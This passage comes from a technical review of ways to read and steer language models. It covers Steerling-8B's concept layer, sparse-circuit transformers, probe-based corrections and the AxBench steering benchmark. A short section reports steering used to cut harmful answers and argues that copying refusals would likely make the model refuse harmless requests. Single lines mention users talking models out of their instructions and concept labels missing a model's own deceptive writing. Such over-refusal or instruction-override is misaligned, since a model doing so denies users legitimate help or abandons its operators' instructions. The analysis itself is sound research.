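The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unnamed concepts to supply the part of $h$ that the true named concepts leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The independence term $L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ to keep the unnamed part from repeating the named part. This penalty detects only linear relationships, but the last layer is linear too. Training also switches off the remainder at random to discourage the model from depending on it.

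None of this stops leakage by itself, because training on $L_{\text{LM}}$ still favors concept scores that carry extra information about the next word. Steerling therefore uses a gradual version of Koh and colleagues' independent training. At first, the last layer always receives labelled concepts instead of predicted ones. Over the first half of pretraining, this falls to half the time. It then falls to zero during a further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training", because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use.

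A trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter version suggests that using the true concepts throughout pretraining helps keep each concept matched to its name. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that its vector $K_c$ raises most, and Mistral rated how well they fit the name. The average rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the share of true concepts stayed at one half, but levelled off near 2.6 when the share fell to zero during pretraining. The two versions did equally well on language tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the poorer match.

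### What the 0.876 counts

The most prominent measure of Steerling's transparency is its concept contribution of 0.876. The formula is

$$\frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|}$$

averaged over predictions. It adds the unnamed concepts to the named ones. If the named concepts contribute 0.5, the unnamed ones 8.26 and the remainder 1.24, the result is 0.876, although only 5 percent comes from concepts a person can read. Swapping the first two numbers gives the same result. For someone who wants control through names, the unnamed concepts are a side channel, and 0.876 is only a ceiling on the average share of the named ones.

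Because the calculation uses absolute values, it also counts effects that cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the combined contribution of the named and unnamed concepts is 10/11, or 91 percent, even though their net effect on the final score of 1 is zero.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder but decided to keep it. Removing it raises the measure to 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation where guessing gives 25 percent, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36.

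Steerling's low concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence that it recognises individual concepts, because the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as the labelling model's test output suggests, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. To know whether Steerling recognises "anaphylaxis", a user would need its accuracy on that concept.

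### The cost in capability

Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size average about 58 percent, ranging from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used two to 16 times as much computing power, so a gap of six points is respectable. The gap is wider among versions that follow instructions, where Steerling averages 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and five comparable models average about 45 percent.

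These comparisons mix the effect of the concept layer with differences in data, design and computing power. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without it, both diffusion models and ordinary ones that write from left to right. They conclude that the concept layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. One reason is that the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the network grows, so the concept layer takes up about 89 percent of a model with a 10-million-parameter network but only 4 percent of Steerling.

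Extrapolation from the small models also predicted Steerling's language-modelling loss fairly well, giving 2.61 against an actual value of 2.72. But Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest runs behind that forecast, and Guide Labs did not train an eight-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison. The claim about how much the concepts affect performance at full size therefore rests on extrapolation, though the forecast's accuracy makes it more believable.

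The transparency measures also improved with scale. Larger runs had lower concept losses, less overlap between named and unnamed concepts, a higher concept contribution and vectors that better matched their names. None of these measures involves changing a concept and checking the resulting text. Madsen and colleagues did that separately, and only for Steerling itself.

### Why steering starts before the concept layer

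The obvious way to steer Steerling is to raise a score in its concept layer. The exact sum then gives the immediate effect on every token. Only a linear layer follows, so each unit of "sports" adds the same amount to the score for "goal" whether a noun, a verb or a comma should come next. The layers that work out grammar and context have already run, so the change can affect them only at the next step, after the model has written a new token.

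For this reason it makes sense to intervene earlier. Steerling's method takes the concept's vector, scales it to length 1 to get a direction $e_c$, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position in a series of layers before the concept layer:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma e_c$$

The remaining layers can then fit sports into the sentence. The strength $\gamma$ has to differ between concepts because some directions affect token scores more than others. The software sets $\gamma$ so that the largest boost to any token would equal a fixed target if the direction went straight to the last layer. With a target of 5, a direction that raises any token's score by at most 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 10.

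A user who steers this way can't calculate the exact result in advance from the concept layer, because the added direction first passes through nonlinear layers. Those layers may change other named concepts, the unnamed ones and the remainder before the model sums them. The user can still see afterwards which concepts contributed to the output. Opaque models have the same limitation, but Steerling has the advantage that the direction is one it already uses, so nobody has to estimate it from the model's activity.

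### When the pretrained model did not steer

Madsen and colleagues tested a late pretraining checkpoint with the procedure of AxBench, a steering benchmark on which even simple baselines had outperformed sparse autoencoders. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, once for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and again for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, the researchers also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

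| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Steering also failed completely for some concepts, which the averages don't show. For roughly a third of the less frequent concepts, the concept's score stayed near zero at every strength, even though the researchers added the concept's own vector to the hidden state.

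Their explanation is that nobody had added a concept vector during pretraining, so the model had not learned what to do with one. The intervention lacked validity, one of the five conditions for inherent interpretability. The concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the same training run, so a designer who followed only the transparency measures would have had little warning of this problem.

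### Teaching the model to respond

Mid-training therefore included four short phases of practice, each covering about 400 million tokens. For these phases Guide Labs labelled individual tokens, because the model has to learn where a concept belongs as well as whether it is present. The software added a concept's vector at masked positions where that concept really occurred, and two extra losses rewarded the right response:

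$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \ln k_{c,t} \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \ln P_t(T_c)$$

$I$ is the set of positions that received the vector. The respond loss pushes the concept's score towards 1 at those positions. A score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. A high score is useless if it doesn't change the words the model produces, so the express loss falls as the model gives more probability to $T_c$, the tokens that are unusually common in texts about the concept. If those tokens together have a probability of 20 percent, the loss is 1.6. The ordinary language-modelling loss was also used throughout training, which discourages the model from just listing words typical of the concept.

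The harmonic mean for steering rose from 1.020 to 1.148, which is only about level with the 1.156 that plain prompting had achieved before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the improved model, and prompting may have improved too.

Some of the gain came from steering practice rather than the new losses. In a smaller trial of 10 billion tokens, adding practice to mid-training raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189. Most of the improvement was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244. Practice seems to have taught the model to respond to the added vector without making the text worse. It had almost no effect on the ordinary benchmarks in that trial.

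The researchers say that the trained model activates a target concept after a single injection at a strength of 1, but they give no new count for the less frequent concepts that had failed. Mistral tagged the passages, named the concepts and scored the steered texts, so the same error about a concept could go unnoticed in all three steps.

An earlier test shows how much these scores depend on the setup. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and got a concept score of 0.783 and a quality score of 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 0.997, close to the pretrained result above, but the text was better and expressed the concept less.

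### Removing a concept

Suppressing a concept takes one more step, because its vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. If a publishing concept adds 2 to the score of "paperback" and subtracts 1 from that of "problem", subtracting the whole vector would lower "paperback" by 2 but raise "problem" by 1, and unrelated words could appear too often in the text. Steerling's software therefore subtracts only the positive effects, which leaves the score of "problem" unchanged. It also pushes the earlier layers away from the concept.

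Guide Labs' strongest evidence of useful control concerns harmful requests. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), its team suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers, or copied the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. The share of prompts that led to harmful answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. According to the post, this beat a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

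A fall of 51 points without retraining is substantial, but 29 percent is still far too high for a safeguard. Copying a refusal would presumably also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. The post gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when somebody has to decide which requests need it.

### Correcting missed medical dangers

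Correcting mistakes is harder than adding a topic, and outside researchers have tested Steerling on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) gave the model 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard, such as a dangerous drug combination. One physician had written 200 of the messages, and the rest came from real patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the messages contained a hazard, and Steerling detected 51 of those.

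The intervention results cover the 132 hazards in the messages one physician wrote. Steerling had found 47 of them and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 "hazard concepts" whose scores differed most between hazards the model had found and those it had missed. They then overwrote these scores at every token.

| Intervention | Misses corrected, of 85 | Correct detections lost, of 47 |
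|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Every intervention in the table reduced the model's detections, and hazard concepts did no better than random ones ($p = 0.84$). The 17 corrections that Basu and colleagues highlight came from switching the hazard concepts off, whereas a nurse trying to alert the model to a danger would switch them on.

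Chance may explain most of these changes. Steerling flagged 35 percent of the hazardous messages and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The researchers also generated its original answers with random sampling, where a tiny disturbance can lead to a completely different text. If each disturbed answer had a 36 percent chance of flagging a hazard, regardless of the first answer, about 30 of the 85 misses would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would disappear. These figures are close to the 26 and 29 changes that the random concepts produced.

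This supports the conclusion that the edits had no specific effect. It also makes the study a weak test of correction, because the model had so little skill at the task. The low skill is partly due to the version available at the time, the Steerling of February 2026. Nguyen describes it as a base model, which continues a text and has no special training in following instructions, but the test relied on instructing it to act as a triage assistant. It is unclear whether that version had been trained to respond to concept vectors. Guide Labs' March post gives 1.35 trillion training tokens, which matches the total after mid-training, but it doesn't mention the steering phases.

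Basu and colleagues overwrote scores in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs adds vectors to earlier layers to strengthen a concept. The triage study therefore can't show how well Guide Labs' method would correct mistakes. It does test the kind of intervention that concept bottleneck models have been meant to allow since 2020, and a user who knows that literature would probably try it first.

The scoring added noise because a program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". The list left out "contact doctor", which the instructions had suggested as a possible action. It included "life-threatening", so an answer saying that a symptom was "not life-threatening" would count as a detection. A refined program raised Steerling's detections from 51 to 62. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects answers before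 and after an intervention equally. Equal errors would not bias the comparison in one direction, but random errors can still hide a modest real effect.

The researchers also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but by Guide Labs' count 8 percent are, or about 2,700. They picked concepts by their statistics rather than by name, so some of the 20 in each case may have had nothing to do with medicine. The study shows little about what would happen if a clinician looked up the concept "anaphylaxis" and increased its activation.

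They attribute the failure to a nearly inactive concept layer, with 99.92 percent of scores below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence of inactivity than it sounds, because it leaves about 27 concepts per message above 0.01, and a short message should contain only a handful of the 33,732 topics. The scores of the chosen concepts are more informative. They averaged 0.053 when the model found the hazard and 0.051 when it missed it, a difference so small that these scores are very unlikely to have caused the misses.

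### The same task with an opaque model

Basu and colleagues tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an opaque model that does follow instructions. The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent. Given one hazardous and one harmless message, a linear probe on the model's internal activity would rank the hazardous one higher 98 percent of the time. The researchers infer a 53-point gap between the information in the model's internal activity and the information reflected in its answers.

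The gap is probably smaller than it appears. It is the difference between a ranking score and a detection rate, which are different quantities, and the refined scoring program raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 105. The data also made the probe's task easier, because a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognised only who had written a message would rank a hazardous message above a harmless one about 83 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The probe must have detected more than authorship, but some of its success may have come from writing style.

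Knowing where the information was did not make it easy to use. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 variables linked to hazards, but setting the top 20 to levels typical of detected hazards changed no detections. Adding a direction that separates detected from missed hazards worked better at the highest strength, where it corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 detections. At a low strength, it corrected 5 misses and lost 5 detections, about the same as a random direction.

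That is a better result than any edit to Steerling achieved, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, and they don't report how many harmless messages caused false alarms. Qwen also had the advantage of already being an instruction-following model, so the comparison doesn't show that concept layers make models harder to correct.

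### Training on the labels used for checking

A more basic objection to Steerling's whole approach is that when training rewards a model for matching concept labels, a good match afterwards may show only that the model has learned to match labels. The model could still determine its answers through the unnamed concepts and the remainder, so that the named concepts have little to do with those answers. The labels also describe what a text is about, so a variable that has learned to detect passages about deception won't necessarily become active when the model itself writes something deceptive.

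Steerling's history partly supports the objection. Three of its four transparency measures are training losses or follow closely from one, and they looked mostly good while steering was failing.

The best reply, suggested by Madsen and colleagues' definition of interpretability, is that researchers can test whether the variables match their labels. Because the named variables contribute directly to the output, a researcher can remove a concept and see whether the text changes as its name implies. A concept that was displayed but did not affect the output would fail this test. Training on labels also fixes the names before the model exists, which leaves less room to invent a flattering description afterwards.

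Pretraining did not directly reward the vector for "academic publishing" for making tokens such as "ISBN" more likely, yet the pretrained model's vectors matched their names with an average rating of 3.73 out of 5. This is good evidence that the names describe some of what the variables do. But the rating is only an average, and a concept can make the right words more likely while also carrying information its name doesn't mention. The later rating of 3.77 is less independent, because the express loss had by then directly rewarded typical words.

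The reply refutes the claim that training on labels can only produce a display. It also means that the evidence has to come from interventions, some of which are now part of training because of steering practice. A fairer test would leave a few hundred concepts out of the practice phases, steer with them afterwards, and have people judge whether the text changed as the concepts' names led them to expect.

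## Control without named concepts

A layer of named concepts needs labels and can make a model less accurate, so it is worth having only if it gives people more control than they could get without it. Some researchers train networks with a structure simple enough to understand, and name the parts afterwards. Others keep the network opaque and edit its internal activity.

### Circuits small enough to read

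A neuron in an ordinary language model can be connected to thousands of others, and its activity often fits no single concept. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on Python code. They removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. Only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models, which makes it hard for a model to spread a concept over many neurons.

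The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. It froze every other part at its average value so that only the circuit could respond to the input. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well.

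The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One variable is positive after either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first variable to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

The model could still do a task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the task's circuit, but it did badly when they froze only the circuit. Reading a circuit also let them predict a mistake. One model detects nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. It did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

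This is strong evidence that the explanations are right about what the circuits do. Control requires more than freezing a part at its average, because a person must be able to set the part to a chosen value. In the bracket circuit, one variable has different levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so anyone editing it has to know what each level means. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which swapping two values that the explanation treats as equivalent should change nothing. A variable that looks like a yes or no can carry more information in its exact value, as a leaky concept score does.

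The names also take work. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Carrying an edit over to a dense model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models, so they tried using one to edit a dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at every layer.

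To steer the dense model, they chose one variable in the sparse model and compared its values on two pieces of code, for example one with a double quotation mark and one with a single mark. The change to the dense model's activity at token $t$ is

$$\Delta h_t = s\,(a'_t - a_t)\,r$$

where $a_t$ is the variable's value on the actual code and $a'_t$ its value on the alternative. The vector $r$ is the bridge's translation of that variable, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. If the variable is 3 for a double mark and $-2$ for a single one, a strength of 0.5 adds $-2.5r$.

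This edit made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers set a variable to the value it has for "while True", which should be followed by a colon. This made the colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

These are the paper's only two steering tests, and the researchers call them preliminary. They picked both variables by hand, used a dense model with just four layers, and looked at a choice between two tokens. They didn't measure what else the edit changed in either test.

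### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand a sparse model without first choosing a task. Their method sets one weight to zero, finds the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and gives these to a language model, which writes short rules for when the weight matters. In a sparse model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight matters mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

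To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the original model's loss, $\Delta$ the increase from removing the weight everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss when the weight remains only where the rule applies. The rule's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, but by only 0.002 if the weight is kept where the rule applies. Keeping it there avoids 80% of the increase, so the recovery is 0.8. The researchers also keep the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. If that recovers 0.1, the rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1$, or 0.8. A rule counts as an explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

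The table gives the share of nonzero weights that have an explanation. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

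The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably explained weights, but nine in ten of its nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Someone who knows that a weight affects predictions near "shouted" still doesn't know whether doubling it would make the characters louder.

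### Steering with a single neuron

A model with sparse activity takes less compute to train than one with sparse weights. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models in which each layer except the last two keeps only its 64 largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. The layers have 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, so at most one in 16 is active. They wanted neurons as selective as the variables of a sparse autoencoder, without training an autoencoder afterwards.

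Takahashi and colleagues named a neuron by hand after looking at which words activated it most. They then added a constant between 5 and 30 to its activity at every position and prompted the model with "Once upon a time". Their evidence for control is four sample texts. The "history" neuron produced a passage about the Romans and Greeks, and the "science" neuron one about scientists. The "work" neuron produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine, and the "number" neuron little more than a string of number words. The team did not score success or quality, so the results don't show how often such edits work.

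In the largest model, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 32.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37.5 to 27.9 percent on HellaSwag, which is close to guessing. These are large losses, although the paper describes the models as competitive with ordinary ones. Nobody has measured how well the method controls them.

### Teaching an opaque network to accept corrections

An opaque network has no variable called "bone spur" to overwrite, but its activity may still reveal whether there is one. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this to let people correct concepts in a network trained only on answers. They start by training a probe, $q$, to predict the concepts from the activity $z$ of one layer. When a user enters the concept values $c'$, software looks for new activity $z'$ that fits those values without moving far from the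 old:

$$\min_{z'}\ \lambda L_C(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')$$

Here $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the user's values. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from $z'$. Kulkarni and colleagues' concept controller for image generators makes a similar edit.

The edit can change the probe's output as intended and still leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the probe computes the bone spur's logit as $3z_1 + 4z_2$, and the user's correction should raise that logit by 5. The shortest edit that does this adds 0.6 to $z_1$ and 0.8 to $z_2$. If the rest of the network computes the severity score as $4z_1 - 3z_2$, the score changes by $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. This can happen even if the probe is perfectly accurate, because the network doesn't use the direction that the probe reads.

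Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network to give the right answer after such edits. They change only the layers after the edited one, so the probe stays valid. In the example, if fine-tuning changed the severity score to $5z_1 - 2z_2$, the same correction would raise it by 1.4. Fine-tuning requires a small set of examples with concept labels. In one test on artificial data, corrections still worked well after fine-tuning on 0.5 percent of the original labelled set.

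In these tests, a program again made the corrections by entering true values. Untuned networks already responded to corrections on the AwA2 animal photographs and, to some extent, on CIFAR-10, but not on chest x-rays from a Boston hospital. After fine-tuning, they responded on the x-rays too, and ended up more accurate than an ordinary concept bottleneck trained with concept labels on the whole training set. Before any corrections, given one x-ray with a finding and one without, the fine-tuned network would rank them correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the untuned network and 77 percent for the bottleneck.

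Corrections are unusually informative in the x-ray task. The network predicts whether an x-ray shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 other labels from the same radiologists' reports, most of them particular findings. If a user says that there is a fracture, the right answer is almost certainly yes. This makes the untuned network's failure more striking, but it also gave the fine-tuned network an easy rule to learn.

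Fine-tuning may also teach the network a new response to edits instead of making it use the concept it had already learned. Every edit for "fracture" moves the activity in a direction set by the probe, and the later layers can learn to treat that movement as a signal from the user. Corrections would then work, but they would not show that the network relies on the fracture concept when nobody intervenes, so the probe's readings would still poorly explain its ordinary answers.

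### Correctable neurons without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga made an opaque network correctable without a probe. In an experiment published in June 2026, he assigned one bird attribute to each of 22 neurons in the layer before the output. Training included the loss on the network's answers when the true attributes replaced the values of all 22 neurons. The loss did not directly reward any neuron for predicting its attribute, and several hundred other neurons could carry any information the network needed.

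The finished network named more species correctly as a program corrected the 22 neurons. The neurons had also come to be more active when their assigned attributes were present. When one photograph showed an attribute and another didn't, the assigned neuron was more active for the photograph with the attribute 80.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A likely reason is that the output layer uses the same weights whether a neuron's value comes from the image or from a label. Suppose training on true labels gives the "red crown" neuron a large positive weight for cardinals. Without intervention, the network will then recognise more cardinals if that neuron is active for birds with red crowns, so the ordinary task loss pushes the neuron towards representing red crowns.

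Designers still need labels, because this training uses the true attributes throughout. The opaque network also gives users little transparency. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model scored 93.7 percent on the same measure. Entering a true attribute into the opaque network improves its answer on average, but its neurons are a poor guide to which attributes it has got wrong. Most concept models that fail have the opposite problem of being readable but hard to control.

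The species-level bird labels probably help here too, although the trend was similar on four other sets of concept labels, including the automatic ones for CIFAR-10.

### Adding a direction to a language model

Most work on controlling opaque language models skips training for corrections and adds a vector to the model's activity while it writes. The simplest way to find the vector is to compare texts with and without the concept:

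$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Here $h^+$ is the activity at a chosen layer for texts that contain the concept, and $h^-$ is the activity for other texts. If the averages for two neurons are $(3, 1)$ with the concept and $(1, 1)$ without it, the difference vector is $(2, 0)$. Software usually scales this vector to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the layer's activity at every token.

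A sparse autoencoder finds its vectors without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild a layer's activity $x$ from its variables, called features. Each feature $f$ has an activation $z_f$ and a direction $w_f$. Another language model then suggests a name for each feature from the texts that activate it. To steer, a user can set the feature to a value $\alpha$ and keep the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Because the rebuilding step is linear, this comes to

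$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

Raising a feature from 20 to 100 therefore adds 80 times its direction. As with Steerling-8B's early-layer steering, this amount doesn't measure the final effect on the text.

### AxBench and the gap between detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. It used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with two billion and nine billion parameters, and edited two layers in each. The concepts came from the names of existing autoencoder features, and the methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

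For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary, unrelated requests at 14 steering strengths. Half the requests were used to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2 for the concept but only 1 for relevance and fluency scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$, and an answer rated 0 on any of the three scores 0.

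Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Both columns are averages over the two models and their layers, except for the full fine-tuning figures, which cover only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
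| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning of internal activity | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
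| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

How well a method detects a concept is a very poor guide to how well it steers the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. This can happen because, as in the two-neuron example, a direction that reveals a concept may hardly affect what the model does next.

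ReFT-r1, from the same team, steers more than twice as well as a difference vector and detects concepts about equally well. Its training includes the loss on the text the model writes after the vector is added. Steerling-8B also needed training with its own concept vectors. In both of these cases and in the x-ray networks, control improved after training included interventions.

Prompting still outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. It scored about 1.07 on the larger model and 0.71 on the smaller one, while difference vectors scored 0.24 on both. Raising the steering strength made every method worse at following the request. These are small models from 2024, but if prompting keeps improving as models become more capable, the gap is probably wider in newer ones.

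The comparison favors prompting over steering because developers had trained both models to follow instructions, which prompts rely on. The scores also don't cover some weaknesses of prompts. For example, a user can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic names of the autoencoder features tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so some features may have failed to steer toward a concept because they never represented it.

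AxBench scores can't show whether a built-in concept layer steers better than these methods. Steerling-8B's scores aren't comparable because they use a single fixed prompt and two ratings instead of three. Steering Steerling-8B worked about as well as prompting it had worked before its steering practice, whereas steering Gemma with autoencoder features worked far less well than prompting. That is encouraging for named concepts, but testing both approaches on the same concepts and requests would give much better evidence.

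### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) partly rebutted the AxBench result in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic feature names with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature that is active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others gets that label. They dropped rare tags and any features predicted to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

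Features chosen this way steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma nearly as well as LoRA, though prompting still worked better. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, while autoencoder features had scored below 0.2. The result shows that much of the earlier failure came from how features were chosen and named, and that some features give real control.

AxBench started from 500 given concepts and needed a feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept the pairs that matched best. Their result therefore doesn't show that users can control a concept of their own choosing. A nurse who wants to steer a model towards "anaphylaxis" may find that no feature matches it. With a built-in concept layer, she can at least look up whether the model has a variable for it, but she would still have to test whether changing that variable has the right effect.
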